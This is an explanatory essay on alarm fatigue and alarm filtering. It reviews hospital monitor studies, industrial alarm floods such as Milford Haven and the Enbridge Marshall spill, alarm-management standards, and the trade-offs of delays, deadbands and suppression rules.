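Annotating alarms can establish their predictive value but not the monitor's hit rate, because the annotators never see events that raised no alarm. A monitor can miss events because, if disturbance of the ECG signal continues for long enough, it sounds a technical alarm and suspends all rhythm detection, including detection of lethal rhythms. Drew and colleagues were confident that the monitors had missed no lethal event, because several alarms had preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month.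 But with so few cases, the true miss rate for arrests could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, even though none was missed. Arrests are also the events that a hospital is most likely to discover without an alarm, so they are a poor guide to how often monitors miss briefer or less obvious events.

### Timing nurses on video

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), the children's hospital study that supplied the earlier figures on valid and actionable alarms, also timed the response to alarms, which Drew's team did not do. The researchers in the 2015 study filmed 36 nurses in 40 sessions totalling 210 hours, half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They deliberately approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, so the very low shares of actionable alarms they found may not represent typical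 patients.

The researchers timed only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Timing stopped when the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door. For each alarm, they counted how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The table gives the observed and modelled times, in minutes.

| Setting and earlier nonactionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time (95% confidence interval) |
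|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

Modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest and highest groups. In the observed times on the ward, however, very frequent alarms did not go with a uniform delay. Nurses answered half of the alarms in the highest group within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the lowest group, but a quarter of the alarms in the highest group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

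The slowing could have causes other than the alarms, as the sample was too small to adjust for workload, the patient's age or the severity of illness. Suppose, for example, that nurses answer in 4 minutes when they are free and 12 when they are busy, however many alarms they have heard. If they are busy for a quarter of the alarms in the low-alarm group and three-quarters in the high-alarm group, their average times will be 6 and 10 minutes. The alarms would appear to slow them down, although workload explains the whole difference.

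Slow responses could also increase exposure to false alarms. If a nurse is slow to reach a child whose sensor has slipped, the monitor keeps sounding false alarms, which then count as exposure before the next response. A nurse who checked the child ten minutes ago may also have good reason not to hurry back. Most alarms for clinical conditions also sent the nurse a text message, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse who couldn't see the patient therefore had to judge from memory and context whether to go.

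### The larger study of 2017

Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, returned to the question with a larger sample and a model that considered several influences together. The team filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours on a medical unit of the same hospital. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect it. Other circumstances did:

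| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 | Nurse had more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | None had | 10.7 |
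| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The 2017 result weakens the case that recent nonactionable alarms caused the delays on the ward in 2015. It does not answer the question for intensive care, which the second study did not include. It also does not rule out a slower effect, because a two-hour count cannot measure habits that form over years. Every nurse in the hospital had worked among frequent alarms, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. New nurses responded more quickly, which might mean that experienced nurses had formed such habits, or equally that they had learned which alarms could wait.

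Bonafide and his co-authors favour the explanation that nurses combine clues, such as the type of alarm and the child's recent history, into an intuitive judgement of whether a life is in danger. This resembles the reasoned discounting in laboratory experiments, except that nurses have far more information than a volunteer with one gauge. The clues seem to work. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives an average response time of under one minute for the actionable alarms. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), no delay endangered any of the 100 patients.

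Two things limit this reassurance. The 2015 study automatically counted an alarm as actionable if a nurse attended to and treated it, but counted a neglected alarm as actionable only if a reviewer recognised the neglect on film. The sample is also small for such a rare outcome. With no harm among 100 patients, the true proportion harmed could still be about 3%, which would be a very serious problem in a hospital treating thousands of children a year.

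In this study, nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two, and responses slowed slightly with each hour of a shift. Better alarms would give a nurse with three patients more time only by reducing needless trips.

### Evidence from other hospitals

Few researchers have tested whether alarm load slows nurses down. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) includes 24 observational studies of hospital monitor alarms. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%, partly because the studies defined and measured it differently. Nine of the studies examined responses to alarms, but only two, including the 2015 video study, compared response times with alarm load.

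Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed nurses' responses to oximeter alarms among adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach patients in the quarter with the most alarms, against 45.4 seconds for those in the quarter with the fewest. They were not slower where more of the alarms had been false, contrary to what discounting predicts. Overload or desensitisation fits better, although the difference in response times was only 12 seconds and barely reached statistical significance.

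Paine and colleagues also list Billinghurst's 2003 study of a cardiac care unit, in which nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their alarms was valid. This is consistent with nurses discounting unreliable alarms, but those nurses also had sicker patients and so probably more to do.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An increase of 128 alarms an hour was associated with one more second of delay for high-severity alarms, while an increase of only 4.8 was associated with the same delay for low-severity ones. The rural department averaged 30 alarms an hour and the urban and academic ones 120. That difference would add an estimated delay of less than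 one second for the most serious alarms and about 19 seconds for the least serious. Staff under heavy load seem to have let minor alarms wait so that they could still respond quickly to serious ones. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, and a quick confirmation may mean only that someone wanted to stop the noise.

If alarm load caused slow responses, reducing it should make them faster. Afua Kunadu tested this in an intensive care unit and presented the results at a 2017 conference of chest physicians. According to a summary in Medical Xpress (2017), the results challenged the presumption that fewer alarms necessarily mean less fatigue and faster responses. A reader commenting on the report in MDedge (2017) understood that responses had become significantly worse. Kunadu suggested that clinicians might need years to relearn that alarms are worth answering. A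 conference presentation is weak evidence, and changes in staffing or patients could explain the result, but it is still a reason not to judge an alarm programme by the number of alarms it removes.

### Asking nurses about alarm fatigue

Filming nurses is slow and expensive, so many researchers use questionnaires instead. The resulting fatigue scores record how staff experience alarms, which matters in its own right, but they do not measure the miss rate because nurses cannot report alarms they never noticed. To calculate a miss rate, researchers need to know how many real events occurred and how many of them went unanswered.

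*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) combined a questionnaire with camera observation in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms. Of 62 nurses, 56 completed the questionnaire. The researchers also placed cameras in the rooms of ten infants for about 2,400 hours and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. When the nurse was outside the room, someone entered within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms.

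In the questionnaire, 23% of nurses said they responded to a critical alarm by going to the room immediately. This is a share of nurses, so it does not confirm the similar percentage of alarms answered promptly. If 23% of nurses always went at once and the rest did so for half of their alarms, the questionnaire result would be the same, but the unit would answer about 60% of alarms promptly.

Even the 26% figure from filming is not a hit rate, because Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came and did not independently judge each infant's condition. Half of the alarms for low oxygen lasted 10 seconds or less, and half of those for a slow heartbeat lasted 6 seconds or less, so many ended before a nurse could reach the infant. Nurses first looked at their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the infant. They were more likely to go if the alarm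 continued, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. An unanswered alarm in this unit may therefore have been a neglected danger or a brief dip that nurses were right to leave alone, and the study cannot distinguish between them.

Self-reports and measurements can also give opposite results. Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room. In the American videos of 2017, nurses took almost twice as long to respond when family were present, perhaps because they expected a relative to call for help. Both could be true, since the hospitals differ, but the contrast shows the risk of inferring behaviour from self-reports.

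The same caution applies to links between alarm fatigue and burnout or missed care. Suppose nurses who score high on a fatigue scale also report more exhaustion and more unfinished tasks. Frequent alarms may have worn them out, or exhaustion may have made ordinary alarms harder to bear. Short staffing could also cause the alarm fatigue, the exhaustion and the unfinished tasks. A bad week can raise all of a nurse's scores, because the same person answers every question. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the alarms on some units and not others, then measuring alarm responses and missed care without relying on the nurses' own accounts.

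### Deaths and incident reports

Alarm fatigue became a public concern in the United States after a patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010. Several low heart rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that this was a sign of alarm fatigue, which had contributed to the death. Drew and colleagues quote this finding and cite a February 2010 newspaper article by L. Kowalczyk for the case.

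The case shows that alarms can sound repeatedly before a death without anyone responding, but it is weaker evidence of why. The investigators inferred fatigue because staff did not remember the alarms. Those staff may have stopped noticing the sound, but they may also have heard it, judged it unimportant and forgotten it, and some may have been too far away to hear it. One case is also not enough to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

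The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reviews unexpected deaths and serious injuries in care, which it calls "sentinel events". In 2013 it named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events. The claim often appears as background in research papers, including the 2015 video study, which took it from the Commission's 2013 alert and a medical journal's news report on that alert. The ranking covers only incidents already classed as alarm-related, so it does not measure the risk to a patient or the share of missed alarms caused by fatigue.

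The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a separate database of medical device problems. The FDA and an association for medical instrumentation warned of deaths after staff had silenced monitor alarms. Drew and colleagues cite the report of a 2011 meeting on alarm safety for this warning. Alarm fatigue may lead staff to silence an alarm, but they can also silence one by mistake, or do it to let a patient sleep and forget to switch it back on.

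Death totals from either database are hard to interpret. An incident is recorded only if someone recognises and reports it. When a very ill patient dies, staff may see nothing unusual and never check whether an alarm had sounded, so the total undercounts missed alarms. The total is too high as a count of deaths from alarm fatigue, because "alarm-related" can also cover a monitor with the volume turned down, a limit set wrongly or a sensor that nobody attached. Adding the two totals can count a death twice, since it may appear in both databases. Neither total comes with a denominator, such as the number of real events for which an alarm sounded, so nobody can calculate a miss rate or tell whether it is rising.

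Paine and colleagues similarly found that the argument for national action rested largely on anecdotes, incident databases and small studies. The 2015 video study also noted a lack of earlier evidence linking nonactionable alarms to slower responses or to harm. This lack of evidence does not show that harm is rare, because few hospitals film their wards and a delayed response that ends well leaves almost no record.

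### What American hospitals had to do

The Joint Commission acted on the incident reports without waiting for better studies, announcing a National Patient Safety Goal on alarms in 2013. The goal required accredited hospitals to make alarm safety a priority, identify the alarms that most needed managing and, by 2016, have policies and procedures for managing them. APSF (2019), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, was still citing the goal.

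The goal let hospitals choose their own methods, such as wider limits or a short delay before an alarm sounds. As Paine and colleagues describe it, the goal did not require hospitals to measure how quickly staff responded or how many real events they missed. A hospital could therefore comply by writing policies that made its wards quieter, without finding out whether patients in danger received help sooner.

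## Alarm floods in industrial plants and control rooms

On a hospital ward, most alarms are false or need no action. In a refinery or power station, a single fault can raise hundreds of alarms that are all correct, because the equipment is connected. If a valve jams shut, liquid backs up in the vessel before it, flow drops in the pipe after it, and a pump further along may stop for lack of liquid. Each change crosses a threshold and raises its own alarm. The predictive value of these alarms may be close to 100%, but the operator still has to work out which one points to the cause.

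The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's guidance for chemical plants, *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage. In practice, a flood begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A standing alarm stays on for as long as its condition persists, and after about 24 hours it counts as stale. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, often because a reading hovers around the threshold. One that sounds every ten seconds adds 60 alarms in ten minutes, so the operator cannot tell from a high count how many things have gone wrong.

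### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

Concern about alarm overload grew after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but operators believed it had closed because a light on the control panel reflected only the command to close it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

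A misleading valve signal also contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery that morning, about five hours before the explosion. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a control valve was shut while the control system indicated it was open. The valve was the outlet of a process vessel, and pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, where a refinery burns off excess gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and one of its pipes broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

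In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had shared the alarms equally and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes. HSE found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have shown that liquid was entering but not leaving. Without one, the operators had to infer this from separate readings while new alarms kept arriving.

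The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarm count covers the last few minutes of a disturbance that lasted for hours. Fewer alarms in those minutes might have helped the operators escape or limit the damage, but a clear display earlier in the day would have given them time to find the closed valve.

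### An alarm explained away at Marshall

Sixteen years later, staff in a pipeline control room had the right alarm and plenty of time to act, but they dismissed it. On 25 July 2010, Line 6B, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, broke near Marshall, Michigan. It leaked for more than 17 hours before anyone in the company's control room in Edmonton, Alberta, realised. The account below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

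The control room used software that compared the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving it and raised an alarm when the two did not match. A leak causes a mismatch, but so does column separation, in which a vapour bubble forms in the pipe and incoming oil fills the gap instead of flowing out at the far end. An analyst, in effect a human filter between the detector and the operator, judged whether each leak alarm was valid.

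| Time, 25–26 July | What the control room could observe | What staff concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:03 p.m. | At least 11 alarms during a planned shutdown, including a severe leak alarm | The analyst blamed column separation |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | More leak alarms. Oil entered at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons arrived | Staff kept pumping for an hour, then stopped |
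| 6:35 a.m. | The imbalance remained unexplained | A second analyst called the alarm "false", and a supervisor advised trying again |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Staff stopped the line again |
| 10:16 a.m. | An operator had found the previous evening's pressure drop in the records | A regional manager doubted there was a leak and allowed a third start |
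| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker telephoned to report oil in a creek | Staff began closing valves within a minute |

The first five minutes barely met the definition of a flood, but the number of alarms does not explain the next 17 hours. Staff noticed the leak alarm, consulted the right specialist and discussed the problem repeatedly. The night-shift operator remarked that the line might be leaking. An operator at the receiving terminal also suspected a leak, but the analyst dismissed the concern.

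Column separation was a reasonable first guess. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that Line 6B had three such episodes in the previous 12 months, and quotes pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz's estimate that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Few of the staff had experienced a rupture, and the NTSB concluded that repeated alarms from column separation had affected their ability to interpret these alarms. This resembles the discounting in laboratory experiments, although here the staff had a specific theory about why the alarm was wrong.

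The second analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation. Once staff accepted this, they could explain away any further leak alarm in the same way. They needed evidence that did not depend on the software, and some was available. The ground around Marshall was fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely, and old alarm records showed that leak alarms on this line were rare. Pressure at the Marshall pumping station had also dropped to zero. Neither analyst's diagnosis prompted the operators to check the elevation profile or the records first.

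Such checks could have quickly changed the estimated probability of a leak. Suppose that Kuprewicz's estimate is right and only one leak alarm in 100 is real. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is ten times as likely in a leak as in column separation raises the probability of a leak from 1% to about 9%. A second clue of the same strength, if independent of the first, raises it to about 50%. The strength of these clues is an assumption.

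Even a 1% chance of a leak was worth investigating. The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken line, or 81% of the oil released, and the cleanup cost more than $767 million. If the cost rose in proportion to the volume, the restarts accounted for about $620 million. A 1% risk of that loss would justify spending about $6 million on a check. Most leaks would cost far less, but so would sending someone to walk the pipe. A shift leader suggested doing so at 10:16 a.m., but the regional manager thought it unnecessary.

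### Silence that meant nothing

The staff also misread the absence of an alarm. The first leak alarm cleared within minutes, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure. But the alarm had cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, which left no imbalance for the software to detect. While the line was shut down, the lack of a leak alarm gave almost no information about whether it was leaking.

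Later, the regional manager argued that people near Marshall would have smelled a rupture and telephoned. They had been telephoning since 9:25 the previous evening, but they called the local emergency number. Dispatchers there received eight calls about the smell and never contacted Enbridge. Firefighters responding to the first call searched with gas detectors that could probably detect oil only at very close range. They found no gas, and the dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. Control room staff never checked with anyone in the area, and the NTSB concluded that they had misinterpreted the lack of calls as evidence that the line was intact.

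Enbridge had a rule that should have prevented the long restarts. In 1991, staff in the same control room had blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota and kept pumping for over an hour. According to investigators quoted in The Tyee (2012), that spill of 1.7 million gallons led Enbridge to adopt a ten-minute limit on pumping when staff could not explain what was happening. In 2010, staff ran the line for about an hour and then for another half hour. During the first restart, a shift leader relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time when column separation was already known to exist. The draft assumed that staff had already identified the problem, which was the question the ten-minute limit was meant to settle.

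One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Each time they exceeded it and the pressure returned, they had reason to believe the limit was too cautious. The NTSB recommended that staff train as teams, partly because everyone had deferred to the analyst without looking for another explanation.

### What the industrial standards require

Industry's main guide to alarm design is EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. Two formal standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, cover the same subject. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the guide's fourth edition came out that December, with updated terminology and new material on remote sites.

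An alarm must report a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that only records a change in the plant should not be an alarm, even if it is accurate. The fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) treats alerts, events and prompts as separate functions from alarms. Plant engineers decide in advance whether each type of alarm is actionable, whereas the hospital studies classified each alarm after it had sounded. An alarm that the engineers approved can therefore still sound when the operator has nothing to do.

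This review is called rationalisation. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, a company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document defining what counts as an alarm and how to rank its priority. A team of specialists then checks each existing or proposed alarm against that document and records why it is needed. Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so a plant whose system is otherwise sound may begin with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Common remedies include short delays and deadbands. A deadband keeps an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved back some way past the threshold.

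Any agreed change must then go through a formal approval process. Operators may also "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which hides it temporarily until a control such as a time limit brings it back. These steps leave a record of which alarms a plant has removed or hidden and why. The record matters because a sensible exclusion can become dangerous when the plant changes.

The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests testing proposed changes on the alarms of the past month or year. This can give a good estimate of how many alarms the changes would remove, but a much weaker estimate of the filter miss rate, because a typical month may contain no serious fault. A plant would also need to replay records of past accidents and near misses and check whether the alarms that mattered would still have reached the operator in time.

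Rationalisation might have helped at Milford Haven, where operators faced many alarms at once. It would probably have kept the leak alarm at Marshall, because that alarm indicated a serious problem and required a definite response. Enbridge's procedure gave staff ten minutes to rule out a leak or shut the line down if there were one or two signs of a leak, and required an immediate shutdown and emergency notifications if there were three. The first alarms included three signs. The line was already shutting down, but treating the alarms as a suspected leak could have prevented the restarts.

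### Targets and the evidence for them

The standards also give target figures that a plant can use to track its alarm system over time. The table shows the targets in the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, which are drawn from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and the third (previous) edition of EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, for each operator's console | About 1 | More than 2 |
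| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | More than 5% |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure given |

The guidance justifies the first target by saying that an operator should take about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. This is a plausible working assumption about an average task, but some alarms take seconds to deal with and others take hours. It also does not explain the flood threshold, which leaves an operator only one minute for each alarm. ABB, a control system manufacturer, describes an earlier set of EEMUA figures as "only rough estimates" that each control room must adapt.

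Other versions of the targets are more lenient. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from another manufacturer, gives a target of under 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes, and recommends action only when a system spends more than 5% of its time in flood. It says that many companies copy the targets in their alarm reports from EEMUA's guide. The widespread use of these targets is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

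At least one target, the 1% share for the ten most frequent alarms, is hard to take literally. A console that meets the average target receives 144 alarms a day. Even if all 144 were different, the ten most frequent would make up 7% of them, a share rated as poor in the table. Over a month, meeting the 1% target would require more than 1,000 different alarms to sound about equally often. The target may still help a plant find its worst repeating alarms, but it cannot be a measured limit on what operators can handle.

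Averages can also hide the most dangerous minutes. If a console received one alarm every ten minutes for a 30-day month, plus the 275 alarms from the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, its monthly average would rise only from 1 to 1.06 per ten minutes. It would be in flood for 0.025% of the month, far below the 1% limit. Only the maximum count in ten minutes would show the problem. A plant could also meet the 1% limit while spending up to seven hours a month in flood, possibly during the events when operators most need alarms.

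The IChemE Safety Centre recognises that alarms matter most when a plant is unstable, and it has separate measures for normal and disturbed conditions. But it does not measure whether operators found the fault or how long they took.

A simulator can supply the missing measure, because the instructor knows which fault is present. Researchers could give operators the same fault at different alarm rates, then record whether they identified the cause and how quickly. They would also need to include harmless disturbances that resemble the fault. Most of the Enbridge operators NTSB interviewed had encountered leaks mainly in scheduled annual exercises, where a leak is far more likely than on an ordinary shift. An operator who easily recognises a leak in an exercise, because they expect one, may still mistake it for column separation at work.

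## Filtering by fixed rules: delays, deadbands and suppression

Many alarm filters are simple rules written in advance. A monitor may wait some seconds before it sounds, or a control system may ignore a low-flow alarm while the pump is switched off. Because the equipment applies the rule the same way every time, it is fairly easy to work out which alarms it will suppress, but harder to foresee which real events will go without an alarm as a result.

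| Rule | What it removes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Wider limit | Alarms for readings just outside the old limit | A mild or slow decline that stays between the old and new limits |
| Delay | Alarms that would end before the delay does | A short event, however severe, and the start of every longer one |
| Deadband | Repeated alarms from a reading that hovers at the limit | A second event that begins before the first alarm has cleared |
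| Averaging | Alarms from isolated jumps in the signal | A brief, deep change that the normal readings around it dilute |
| Grouping | Copies of an alarm already on the screen | A separate event of the same type |
| Shelving | One troublesome alarm, for a limited time | A real fault in the same equipment during that time |
| Suppression by place or state | Alarms that staff expect in a certain area or during a certain activity | A real event that happens there or then |

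Suppose an oximeter alarm with a deadband starts below 90% and clears only at 92%. A reading that swings between 89% and 91% then produces one continuous alarm instead of a new one at every swing. But if a nurse silences that alarm and the patient's saturation falls to 80% before the alarm clears, it may not sound again. A second alarm set at a lower limit would signal the further drop.

Averaging and delays both filter out short disturbances, but a severe one can still trigger an alarm after averaging. For example, suppose a patient's saturation falls from 95% to 75% for five seconds on a monitor with a lower limit of 85%. Averaged over eight seconds, the reading drops to 82.5% and the alarm sounds. Averaged over 20 seconds, it drops only to 90% and the monitor stays silent. A deep enough fall would still trigger the alarm, because it would pull the 20-second average below the limit. A ten-second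 delay on the raw reading would suppress the alarm for any five-second fall, however deep.

Grouping and shelving do not depend on the size of the reading. If a rule merges alarms of the same type that come within 30 seconds of each other, three falls in oxygen 20 seconds apart appear as one alarm. An operator who shelves a tank's level alarm for a shift because the sensor sticks will also get no alarm if the tank overflows. Shelving is temporary, but suppression by place or state often has no time limit. The exclusions that security teams write for known harmless programs work in much the same way.

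### How much a delay gains and costs

The effect of a delay can be calculated if each sample of the signal is independent of the last. Suppose that noise alone crosses the limit with probability 0.05 per sample and that a fault crosses it with probability 0.90. A detector that sounds at the first crossing gives a false alarm every 20 samples on average. If it must see *k* crossings in a row, and each has probability *p*, the mean wait is

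mean wait = (1 − pᵏ) ÷ [(1 − p) × pᵏ]

With three crossings in a row, the formula gives about 8,420 samples for noise and 3.7 for a fault.

| | First crossing | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between false alarms | 20 samples | 8,420 samples |
| Mean time to detect a lasting fault | 1.1 samples | 3.7 samples |
| Chance of detecting a fault that lasts 2 samples | 99% | 0% |
| … that lasts 3 samples | 99.9% | 73% |
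| … that lasts 5 samples | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| … that lasts 10 samples | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

At one sample a second, the rule would cut false alarms from one every 20 seconds to one every two hours and 20 minutes, and would delay the alarm for a lasting fault by less than three seconds. However, it misses about a quarter of faults that last three samples and all faults that last two.

The calculation overstates the benefit of the delay, because real noise is rarely independent from one sample to the next. If a child kicks and disturbs the sensor, the reading may stay wrong for several seconds. Suppose noise still crosses the limit in 5% of samples, but each crossing has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next sample. The crossings then come in bursts that last five samples on average and begin about every 100 samples. About 64% of these bursts last at least three samples,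 so requiring three crossings in a row lengthens the average gap between false alarms only from 100 samples to about 156.

A delay works well when samples are independent because each one adds new evidence, but three readings from the same burst are hardly more informative than one. To remove 99% of the bursts, the detector would have to wait for 22 crossings in a row. A fault that crosses the limit in 90% of samples would often break the run and restart the count, so detecting it would take about 92 samples on average. A designer therefore needs to know how long disturbances and real events last on the actual equipment.

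### Delays in intensive care and a newborn unit

Görges (2011), *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, includes a study, first published in 2009, that measured some of these durations in a hospital. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of patients on ventilators in a Utah intensive care unit and recorded 1,214 alarms, half of which lasted 17 seconds or less. Alarms counted as effective if qualified staff took a related action within five minutes of the alarm's end, and 23% met this definition. Another 36% were classed as ineffective because no qualified person came in response or was there at the time, and 41% as ignored because staff were present but took no action, or silenced the alarm from the nursing station.

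From the recorded durations, Görges calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ineffective and ignored alarms, and a 19-second delay 67%. Nobody tested the delays on patients. A delay removes only alarms that clear by themselves. The 177 alarms from infusion and feeding pumps continued until someone attended to them, so a delay would only have postponed them.

The study also considered suppressing alarms during care tasks. Suctioning the airway, washing, repositioning and mouth care set off 152 ineffective or ignored ventilator alarms, which software could silence if it recognised these tasks. The 19-second delay alone would cut ineffective and ignored alarms from 934 to about 307. Adding task recognition would remove only about 33 more, leaving 274, and would risk silencing a true alarm if a breathing tube came loose while staff were turning the patient.

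These figures describe the alarms that staff did not act on, and a delay could still hide something important in two ways. Some ineffective alarms may have been real events that nobody answered, and the delay would also remove alarms that staff did act on. About 547 of all the alarms lasted less than 15 seconds, but only about 479 of the alarms that a 14-second delay would remove were ineffective or ignored. Much of the difference is probably short effective alarms. In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a commentary for critical care doctors, Pierson (2009) asked whether a 19-second delay would be safe. He thought it might be if alarms for events such as a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once.

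A recent study from Nairobi has far more data. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,212 hours of oximeter recordings from 49 premature babies. They counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less, and concluded that a longer delay would effectively reduce the alarm load. The monitors already averaged readings over eight seconds and had a default delay of 15 seconds. If the durations were measured from the start of each alarm, adding 30 seconds to the delay would remove most of the short alarms. It would also delay nearly 72,000 longer alarms by another 30 seconds.

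The 87% figure does not describe the oxygen alarms very well. Masabo and colleagues counted 98,047 oxygen alarms, and 20% of the low-oxygen alarms and 40% of the high-oxygen alarms lasted a minute or more. Oxygen and pulse rate alarms together make up only about a fifth of the total, so the rest may be repeated triggers or other kinds of alarm.

A short alarm may also indicate a real danger. Masabo and colleagues did not compare individual alarms with the babies' condition or with what the nurses did. All the babies were receiving drugs for apnoea of prematurity, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly pauses, so some brief falls in oxygen may have been events that the monitors were meant to detect.

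A more selective rule, switching off the upper oxygen limit only for babies breathing ordinary air, might remove many alarms at less risk. In Nairobi, 44.5% of all oxygen readings were above the upper limit of 96%. A high reading is reassuring in a baby breathing ordinary air, but in a baby on extra oxygen it can mean too much oxygen, which can damage the eyes. The study protocol recommended this rule, but staff did not apply it consistently. The rule depends on the baby's treatment, which the oximeter does not detect. It is weakest when treatment changes, because a baby who goes back on extra oxygen needs the upper limit again.

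### Trials that counted alarms and trials that looked for harm

Hospitals have also changed the settings on monitors already in use. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that targeted low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them. The team widened the limits in steps from 90–95% to 86–97%, lengthened the delay from 10 to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. The targeted alarms fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour, and the rate was 6 in later checks.

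Widening the limits to 88–97% reduced the rate from 14 to 10. Doubling the delay for low readings, with the same limits and the old sensor, brought it down to 6. The new sensor had no consistent effect, since the rate was lower with it under the short delay but higher under the long one.

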